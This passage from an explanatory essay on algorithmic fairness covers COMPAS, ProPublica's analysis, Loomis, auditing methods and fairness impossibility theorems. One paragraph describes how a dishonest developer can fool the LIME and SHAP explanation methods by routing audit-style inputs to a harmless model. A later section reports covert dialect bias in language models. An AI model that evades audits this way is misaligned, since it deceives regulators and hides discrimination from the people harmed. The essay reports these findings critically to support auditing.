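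Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reran the experiment with these criticisms in mind. On the original data they got nearly the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. On three other datasets, the algorithms were more accurate than people. When the task was to predict whether defendants would be arrested for violent crime, as only 11 percent were, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. Volunteers were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it.

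Untrained people therefore match COMPAS only under favourable conditions. The claim about simple models has held up better. A regression that Lin and colleagues trained on the few facts shown to the volunteers also reached 89 percent accuracy on violent crime, although accuracy is a poor test there because a rule predicting that nobody will be arrested would score the same. Rudin and colleagues add that, on several datasets, researchers have matched complex models with models simple enough for a judge to memorise.

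If that is right, courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. Rudin and colleagues take seriously the argument that a company still needs some reward for developing a model, but they answer that academics have always been willing to build such models for free. Their comparison covers only prediction, whereas COMPAS also assesses needs such as housing and addiction treatment, which a model with two inputs cannot assess.

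### Guessing at the inside from the outside

Secrecy also makes it easy for outsiders to misjudge how a model works. ProPublica used a regression to argue that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. The regression assumed that the effect of age is linear, as the company's documentation implies.

Rudin and colleagues checked that assumption by looking at the lowest score anyone received at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record before the current arrest. If age worked as the documentation implied, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, the estimated raw score for general reoffending fell by 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

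The Black defendants in the data, from Broward County in Florida, tended to be younger than the white ones, so a regression that gets the effect of age wrong can attribute some of it to race. After subtracting the bent line, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict what remained of each score. Adding race to their most accurate model cut its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

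Their own reconstruction is a conjecture, as they admit, and only the company could confirm or refute it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drugs, which they expected to correlate with race, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained. They suggest that COMPAS may rely on signs of poverty, such as how hard a defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

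None of this changes the difference in false alarms that ProPublica found. Anyone with the scores and the arrest records can count false alarms, whatever is inside the model, though people disagree about how to interpret the count.

### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) dealt with a defendant who wanted to see how COMPAS calculated its scores. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with a total of six years in confinement.

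Loomis had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, but not the weights or the method of calculation. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, that a score built from group data could not produce an individual sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took gender into account. The two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men.

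All the justices who heard the case upheld the sentence. They reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers and use other evidence to argue that his scores were wrong. They also accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But they limited how judges may use a score. A judge may consider it, for example when setting the conditions of supervision, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a judge treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

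The court also required any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to carry written warnings:

- The company has invoked its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
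- The comparison is with a national sample, nobody has yet validated the scores for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The corrections department was the intended user, for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. The developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to be careful but no way to correct a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still does not know whether it has done so for the defendant, or by how much.

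Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

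The weakest part of the ruling is the idea that checking the answers is enough. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of an error in his COMPAS form. He found the error afterwards, but he could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not know how the score was calculated. Such errors are probably common. If clerks have a 1 percent chance of getting each entry wrong, independently of the other entries, about three in four 137-item questionnaires will contain a mistake.

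### Finding bias without opening the model

An auditor can often find bias without knowing how a model works. One method is to sort the model's scores or decisions by group and compare how many people in each group were refused and how many later defaulted. The other is to change one thing in an input, such as replacing a typically Green name with a typically Blue one on a loan application, and see whether the output changes. Researchers tested employers this way long before machine learning, and now they test language models with résumés.

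Each method misses things that the other finds. The postcode model from the previous section doesn't use the applicant's name, so changing the name doesn't change the score. An applicant from the south of the town scores 0.37 under either name, and the auditor finds no bias. Comparing outcomes would reveal that the average scores of equally reliable Green and Blue applicants differ by 19 points.

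An auditor could change the postcode as well as the name, and the score would fall to 0.13. A fair test should change the postcode if it only reveals who is Green. The case is harder if the postcode also helps predict the risk of default. The auditor has to decide which differences between groups may legitimately affect the result, because this cannot be settled by running the test.

Comparing outcomes can show a gap between groups, but not whether the cause is prejudice, a proxy or a real difference in income. The comparison also depends on a trustworthy record of what happened. The hospital model, for example, looked almost unbiased when judged by patients' costs alone.

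Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company can publish its model's error rates for each group without revealing trade secrets or helping anyone game the model. They propose that if the rates differ greatly, regulators or courts should presume that the company must disclose more, and the company would have to explain the difference or argue against the presumption. This approach doesn't treat an unequal error rate as proof of illegal discrimination. It works only where somebody knows which group people belong to and what happened to them, and a bank often knows neither for the applicants it refuses.

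### Missing data and misleading explanations

US rules generally forbid lenders from asking consumer loan applicants about their race, with mortgages as the main exception. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also leaves auditors without the data they need to detect discrimination. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and errors in those estimates can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

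Suppose a bank refuses 30 percent of Green applicants and 20 percent of Blue applicants. The groups are equal in size, and an auditor guesses each person's group correctly 80 percent of the time. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the auditor will find refusal rates of 28 and 22 percent, a gap of six points instead of ten.

Guessing people's groups from an input that the model uses can exaggerate the gap between groups. If the auditor of the postcode model assumes that everyone in the south is Green and everyone in the north is Blue, the average scores will appear to be 0.37 for Greens and 0.13 for Blues, a gap of 24 points. The true gap is 19 points.

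Software that explains individual predictions might seem to offer a way around missing data. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, run many slightly altered copies of a case through the model and work out which inputs changed the answer most. An auditor can apply them even to a model that nobody understands.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could defeat both methods, which test a model on altered copies of real cases. The copies often combine age, income and record in ways that rarely occur in real people. Slack and colleagues therefore trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones, and used it to send real cases to a model that discriminated and altered copies to one that used only harmless inputs. In one test the discriminating model judged defendants by race alone, yet the explanations could point to an input unrelated to race.

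This attack requires deliberate fraud, and its existence is not evidence that companies use it. It would not fool an auditor who compared the decisions about real people, because those still come from the discriminating model. But because the attack is possible, a regulator should not accept a company's explanations as proof of fairness.

### Covert prejudice in language models

Language models can hide a bias in a different way. A model asked directly about Black people may answer favourably because its developers trained it to. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the same models would judge people by how they wrote. Their 2024 study in *Nature* paired texts in African American English with texts in Standard American English, and some pairs differed only in dialect. Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what the writer was like, what job the writer might have,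 and how a court should treat the writer.

The models linked African American English with strongly negative traits. These associations were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in experiments, and closest to those from before the civil rights movement. When the researchers asked the same kind of question openly about Black people, the newer models gave far more positive answers.

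Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of Standard American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second. No court decides cases this way, so these figures measure prejudice in the models and do not predict real verdicts.

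Larger models showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback, the usual way to make a model polite, improved what the models said about Black people but had no clear effect on how they judged African American English. An auditor who only asked the models about race would have concluded that the prejudice was declining.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar split in a 2025 study. Eight models that do well on standard bias tests still paired groups with stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when given word-association tasks adapted from psychology.

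The newest model in Hofmann's study was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. The study's results may not hold for the models that employers and banks use in late 2026, but the test can be repeated on those models because it needs only pairs of texts and the models' answers.

### Are people any easier to inspect?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, mainly argues that human decisions are harder to examine than a model's. A loan officer who refuses a Green applicant may lie about the reason or may not know it, and nobody can rerun the officer's decision with a different name on the form. With a model, an investigator can look at the training data, see which label the developers chose and rerun an application a thousand times with small changes.

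Müller reports a related argument that demanding explanations from machines is a double standard, because humans often can't explain their own decisions.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say that their argument holds only if someone keeps the records and lets investigators see them. A model makes a thorough inspection possible, but its owner can prevent one. Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital's records, but Rudin and colleagues had to work without many of the inputs to COMPAS, and most police departments would not tell The Markup how they had used PredPol.

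Human decisions are also partly open to inspection. Wisconsin requires judges to explain their sentences on the record so that a higher court can review them. Investigators can compare a loan officer's decisions across groups, or send the officer matched applications. But they can test a model much more often and under identical conditions, if its owner gives them access to the version that made the decisions.

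### When failing to explain is itself unlawful

Some laws prohibit opacity even where nobody has shown bias. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The rule makes no exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone has broken the law even if the model treats every group alike.

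These adverse-action notices help people correct mistakes, but they reveal little about bias. A Green applicant who learns that the reason was "too short a time at current address" cannot tell whether the bank lent to Blue applicants who had moved just as recently.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles the people concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars still disputed the extent of this right to an explanation when Müller wrote in 2020, but two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have since clarified it.

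The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have denied making any decision, and the lender could have said it did not know how the score was calculated.

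In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form an ordinary person could understand, of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

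In Europe, a company that claims a trade secret must now show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Wisconsin justices ruled on COMPAS in Loomis's case without seeing its weights. But the European right applies to automated decisions, so it may not help someone like Loomis, whose judge considered the score alongside other evidence.

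## Measures of unequal error and why they conflict

An auditor with a model's scores and a record of later outcomes can compare groups in several ways, which may give conflicting results. Most of the debate uses four measures. Let *S* be a person's score, *t* the threshold and *G* the person's group. *Y* is 1 if the person has the predicted outcome, such as a default or a new arrest, and 0 if not. P(A | B) means the share of people with property B who also have property A.

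- **Demographic parity:** does the model flag the same share of each group? P(*S* > *t* | *G* = Green) = P(*S* > *t* | *G* = Blue).
- **Equalized odds:** among people with the same outcome, does the model flag the same share of each group? P(*S* > *t* | *Y* = *y*, *G* = Green) = P(*S* > *t* | *Y* = *y*, *G* = Blue), for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1. The first case makes the false positive rates equal and the second the false negative rates.
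- **Predictive parity:** do flagged people have the outcome equally often in each group? P(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *t*, *G* = Green) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *t*, *G* = Blue).
- **Calibration:** does a given score mean the same risk in each group? P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = Green) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = Blue), for every score *s*.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova sets out all four measures, calling demographic parity "statistical parity" and equalized odds "error rate balance". She thinks demographic parity suits hiring or university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and she leaves it out of her analysis of COMPAS.

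A model can be calibrated without having predictive parity, and vice versa. Suppose a bank's scores are perfectly calibrated and it refuses everyone above 0.20. If all the refused Green applicants score 0.25, 25 percent of them would default. If half the refused Blue applicants score 0.25 and half score 0.55, 40 percent of them would default. A given score implies the same risk of default in both groups, but predictive parity fails because the refused Blue applicants are more likely to default than the refused Green ones.

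*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that by the 1970s researchers had shown that several definitions of a fair test could not all hold at once. The dispute over COMPAS brought the same conflict to public attention.

### What ProPublica counted

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported that the COMPAS software was "biased against blacks". The evidence came from Broward County, Florida, where the sheriff's office released the scores of 18,610 people under the state's open-records law. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept only the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing.

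COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk", because the company's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
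| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, a false positive rate of 44.85 percent. For white defendants the rate was 23.45 percent. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had given a low score to 47.72 percent of white defendants and 27.99 percent of Black defendants. COMPAS therefore failed equalized odds on both error rates, and both gaps favoured white defendants.

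The disparity remained when ProPublica used a stricter threshold, counting only high scores as flags. The false positive rates were then 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The disparity grew when measured as a ratio, from about two to about three, but shrank when measured as a difference, from 21 percentage points to 11.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a critique arguing that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Figures from the same table support this, since 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. The company said that unequal error rates were the natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. It also said ProPublica's error figures had "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This objection has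 some merit. A judge can see a defendant's score but cannot know whether police will arrest the defendant again, so the share of flagged people who have a new arrest is more useful to the judge than the false positive rate.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the COMPAS score on the grounds that it was calibrated. They used the definition of bias in the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, which do not count a difference in average scores as bias in itself. Among defendants rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. These differences are small, and if anything the ratings understated Black defendants' risk of re-arrest.

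They also objected that the company had built these scales for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. ProPublica replied that Broward County used the scores mainly before trial. If the scales are unsuitable for that purpose, the criticism applies to the county as well as to ProPublica.

In its reply to the company, ProPublica considered the defendant's perspective. COMPAS had flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants, while 51 percent of all Black defendants and 39 percent of all white defendants were arrested again. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

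That answer also used the wrong denominator. It gave 45 percent as the share of "higher risk" Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified, and 23 percent as the share for comparable white defendants. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged as higher risk. Among the defendants it flagged, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the tool erred slightly more often against white defendants.

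ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a related mistake. A medium or high score multiplied a white defendant's odds of a new arrest by 2.23 and a Black defendant's by 1.61. ProPublica concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. That doesn't follow, because Black defendants started from higher odds. ProPublica's own table shows that 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of flagged Black defendants.

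Neither slip affects the main finding. COMPAS came close to satisfying predictive parity and calibration, and it failed equalized odds badly.

### Why the false positive rates could not match

Chouldechova showed that the two results are connected. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its flagged members who have the outcome. In a group of *N* people:

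1. *pN* people have the outcome, and the model flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome.

*N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

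In any table of correct and incorrect flags, the base rate, positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) together determine the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must therefore differ.

In ProPublica's table, the base rates are 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants. Suppose a tool had the overall PPV of 0.61 and the overall FNR of 0.37 for both groups. The last two factors, (1 − PPV)/PPV and 1 − FNR, would then multiply to about 0.40 for each group. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so the false positive rates would be about 43 and 26 percent. The tool would have equal PPVs and FNRs for the two groups but still produce a gap of 16 or 17 points in false positive rates, compared with the 21 points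 ProPublica found.

Equalizing false positive rates therefore means giving up something else. One option is to keep PPV equal and let the model miss more of the Black defendants who will have a new arrest. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss around 70 percent of them, up from 28 percent. Another is to equalize both error rates and give up equal PPV. If both groups had the overall false positive rate of 32 percent and false negative rate of 37 percent, 67 percent of flagged Black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 56 percent of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases. But the same flag would then mean a different risk for each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged Black defendants more severely.

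She also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentencing. If a rule gave every flagged defendant 12 months more than an unflagged one, then among people who would have no new arrest, Black defendants would serve on average 12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants. Among those who would have a new arrest, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months more. Judges do not follow such a rule, but the example shows why a defendant might care about error rates even if every score is calibrated.

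The disparity also appeared among people without long records. Chouldechova found that Black defendants had higher false positive rates than white defendants with a similar number of earlier offences, including among those facing only minor charges.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns a single threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for whole scores. They asked for three things:

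- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend equalized odds from flags to scores. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

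The proof rests on adding up scores. If ten people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores total 3, and three of them have the outcome. The scores in a whole group must therefore add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

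Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members without the outcome, and *y* the average score of those with it. Calibration requires *x* = (1 − *y*)*p*/(1 − *p*) in each group, and the fairness conditions also require both groups to have the same *x* and the same *y*. When the base rates differ, so does *p*/(1 − *p*), and the equation can hold for both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With Broward County's base rates and an average score of 0.6 for people with a new arrest, calibration requires the average for everyone else to be 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants.

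Neither exception helps a court much, because no one running a risk tool can predict arrests perfectly or choose the base rates. Even with equal base rates, the easiest way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for telling high-risk people from low-risk people.

Demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of scores in both groups, also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the two groups cannot have the same average. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy more than one of three conditions: demographic parity, the same distribution of scores in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in both groups.

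The theorem applies to people as well as machines, because the proof makes no assumption about how the scores were produced. If Broward County's judges had sorted defendants into "risky" and "safe" by instinct, they would have faced the same conflict, because their decisions would produce a table like ProPublica's, with the same identity connecting its entries. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect estimate of who is a carrier will either misstate the risk for one sex or give the healthy people or the carriers of one sex higher scores than their counterparts of the other sex.

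Better predictions shrink the gap in false positive rates, so decision-makers are not all equally unfair. If 80 percent of flagged people in both groups were arrested again and the tool missed only 20 percent of future arrests, the false positive rates at Broward County's base rates would be 21 and 13 percent. The gap would be half what it is at COMPAS's level of accuracy.

### An error in ProPublica's data

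Researchers had tested their theories on ProPublica's files for three years before Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in them by plotting the dates on which the county had scored people. The records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for two years. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest but mistakenly kept them if they did, which added 998 people, all with new arrests, to the data.

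Removing them lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The percentages in the table are calculated from ProPublica's counts and Barenstein's corrected counts.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
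| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rate is calculated only from people without a new arrest, whom the error did not affect. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the others with a new arrest. Chouldechova's argument also still holds, because the base rates still differ by about 12 points.

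The corrected figures weaken Northpointe's defence. Nearly half of all flagged defendants had no new arrest, rather than 39 percent. The gap in predictive parity also grows from four points to six, which is more than chance would easily explain in a sample of this size. The gap disadvantages white defendants: 51 percent of those whom COMPAS flagged had no new arrest, compared with 45 percent of flagged Black defendants. Northpointe had used ProPublica's files for its rebuttal, as had Flores and colleagues, and neither had spotted the problem.

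### Re-arrest and reoffending

Both sides measured reoffending by new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. Police leave many crimes unsolved and sometimes arrest innocent people. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. Many people in ProPublica's "no new arrest" rows may have committed a crime that nobody traced to them.

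This matters more if police catch offenders from one group more often than the other. Suppose 60 percent of each group reoffends, but police catch 80 percent of the Black reoffenders and 60 percent of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 48 and 36 percent, a gap as wide as the one in Broward County, even though the true rates are equal. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose relative to white defendants. It could also understate that relative risk if police caught a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones.

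Flores and colleagues partly agree, writing that differences in re-arrest reflect both defendants' behaviour and the justice system, but they do not regard these differences as a bias in the test. That defence works if the task is to predict arrests. But a judge who wants to protect the public needs to predict crimes, and if arrests are a biased measure of crime, the score will be biased too, as it was in the hospital model that predicted spending instead of illness.

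Arrests for violent crime may be a better guide to actual offending, since police have less discretion over a robbery than over drug possession. ProPublica ran the same comparison for COMPAS's violence score and found false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. Among flagged people, 21 percent of Black defendants and 17 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime. The pattern is the same as for crime in general, but with far more false alarms per correct prediction. Police clear fewer than half of violent crimes, so nobody knows the true base rates for violent crime either.

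### How much the conflict can be relaxed

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people demand. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version. If their three conditions hold to within a small relative error *ε*, then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(*ε*), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(*ε*), where

*f*(*ε*) = √*ε* × max(1, 3√*ε* + 3/4)

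At a tolerance of 1 percent, *f* is about 0.105. Broward County's base rates are 12 points apart, so a score would have to be nearly perfect, averaging about 0.9 for people with a new arrest. At a tolerance of 5 percent, *f* rises to 0.32 and the theorem no longer rules out any score for the county, though a suitable one may still not exist.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that practitioners are usually content with near-equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. In calculations and in experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV at the same time, even with moderate differences in base rates. Near-equality was often easier to achieve when only a few people could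 be selected, as with a limited number of loans or interviews.

Chouldechova's identity gives a rough idea of how many future arrests a tool would have to miss in Broward County to keep its error rates similar across groups. Using ProPublica's original base rates, suppose a tool missed 55 percent of future arrests among Black defendants and 50 percent among white defendants, and 63.5 and 58.5 percent of the people it flagged had a new arrest. The false positive rates would then be 27 and 23 percent, and the groups would differ by no more than five points on all three measures. But the tool would miss about half of all future arrests, while COMPAS missed 37 percent. If the tool missed only 39.5 and 34.5 percent, and the same shares of flagged people had a new arrest, the gap in false positive rates would be nearly seven points. The tool would probably also need a higher threshold for Black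 defendants, since a single threshold tends to miss fewer people in the group with the higher base rate.

Another approach keeps the scores calibrated and equalizes only the errors in the final decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, shows that this is sometimes possible with one threshold for everyone. In an invented example, 50 of 100 Green applicants and 20 of 100 Blue applicants will default.

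| | Score | People | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, higher score | 0.80 | 50 | 40 |
| Green, lower score | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| Blue, higher score | 0.50 | 32 | 16 |
| Blue, lower score | 0.06 | 68 | 4 |

Every score is accurate to the nearest hundredth. A bank that refuses anyone above 0.40 wrongly refuses 20 percent of the reliable borrowers in each group and approves 20 percent of the defaulters in each. These equal error rates don't contradict the theorem, because Green defaulters still have a higher average score than Blue ones. Predictive parity also fails, since 80 percent of refused Green applicants would default, compared with 50 percent of refused Blue applicants. Equal error rates generally require less accurate decisions than the bank could otherwise make, so it would lose some money.

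*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) adds that people may change their behaviour in response to the rule used to judge them, so base rates are not always fixed. It describes earlier work by Jung and others, in which people decide whether to break the law partly based on how a rule will classify them. If the evidence available to the rule is equally informative about both groups, the rule that minimizes crime also has equal error rates for both. Police records are unlikely to meet this demanding condition in a city that patrols one group's neighbourhoods more heavily.

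According to Smola and Smola, meeting several measures at once would still not prove a model fair. They treat each fairness test as a comparison of one average between the groups. A finite list of tests compares only a finite number of averages, so groups that differ at all can pass every test on the list and fail another. This result is correct but easy to overstate, because most of the possible comparisons have no moral importance and someone has to decide which ones do. For example, a bank has done nothing wrong merely because its Green and Blue customers differ in some combination of age and account number.

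Someone also has to decide how large a disparity is acceptable. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers statistical tests of whether a disparity falls outside an acceptable range, rather than the usual test of whether it is exactly zero. A test for certifying a violation must guard against wrongly flagging a model whose true disparity lies anywhere inside the range, while a test for early screening must be sensitive near the edge. The range must be set before either test is used. Bell and colleagues say that the right range depends heavily on context, and that for a programme that gives people help, a large disparity in favour of a disadvantaged group may even be the aim.

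For COMPAS in Broward County, the choice of range makes little difference if the measure is the false positive rate. Allowing for sampling error, the gap was between about 18 and 25 points, well above the 10 points in Bell and colleagues' most generous example. The choice does matter for predictive parity, where the corrected gap of six points would exceed a limit of five but fall within a limit of ten.

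## Moral standards for an acceptable level of bias

Measuring the gap between two groups does not settle whether the gap is tolerable. That takes a moral argument about what a bank, a court or an employer owes the people it judges. There are four main positions:

- Equal error: people who would have done nothing wrong should run the same risk of a false alarm, whatever their group.
- Equal meaning: a given score should stand for the same risk in every group.
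- Comparison: a model's bias is acceptable if it is smaller than the bias of the people who would otherwise decide.
- Refusal: some decisions should not rest on group statistics at all, so no level of bias makes the model acceptable.

### An equal risk of false alarm

The case for equal error has four steps. "Innocent" here means that a defendant would not go on to commit a crime.

1. Jailing an innocent person is a serious harm.
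2. Every imperfect tool flags some innocent people, so a court that relies on one exposes them all to a risk of that harm.
3. A court owes innocent people equal protection from the harms it imposes.
4. Their risk should therefore be the same whatever their race, and the false positive rate measures that risk.

COMPAS fails this test in Broward County, where its false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice the rate for white ones.

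Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil hold the strict view that criminal trials should expose everyone to an equal risk of mistaken conviction. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes her view from theirs. She is concerned only with disparities between protected groups, and she compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives.

Her argument starts from the difference between what to believe and what to do. In one example, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues. The evidence is the same in both trials, but a mistake in the criminal trial would be worse. The jurist William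 Blackstone used a ratio to express how much worse one kind of mistake is than another when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

An institution should weigh false positives against false negatives in the same way for everyone. Airport staff search travellers on a slight suspicion because missing a terrorist would do so much harm, while a jury must be nearly certain before it convicts. Hellman says a tool should not switch between these standards by race and "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but only about half the false negative rate for white defendants.

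But she does not think an unequal ratio proves unfairness. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, nearly all of them should go free, and the ratio of errors would be very different from Blackstone's. The ratio depends on who is arrested as well as on how the court weighs mistakes.

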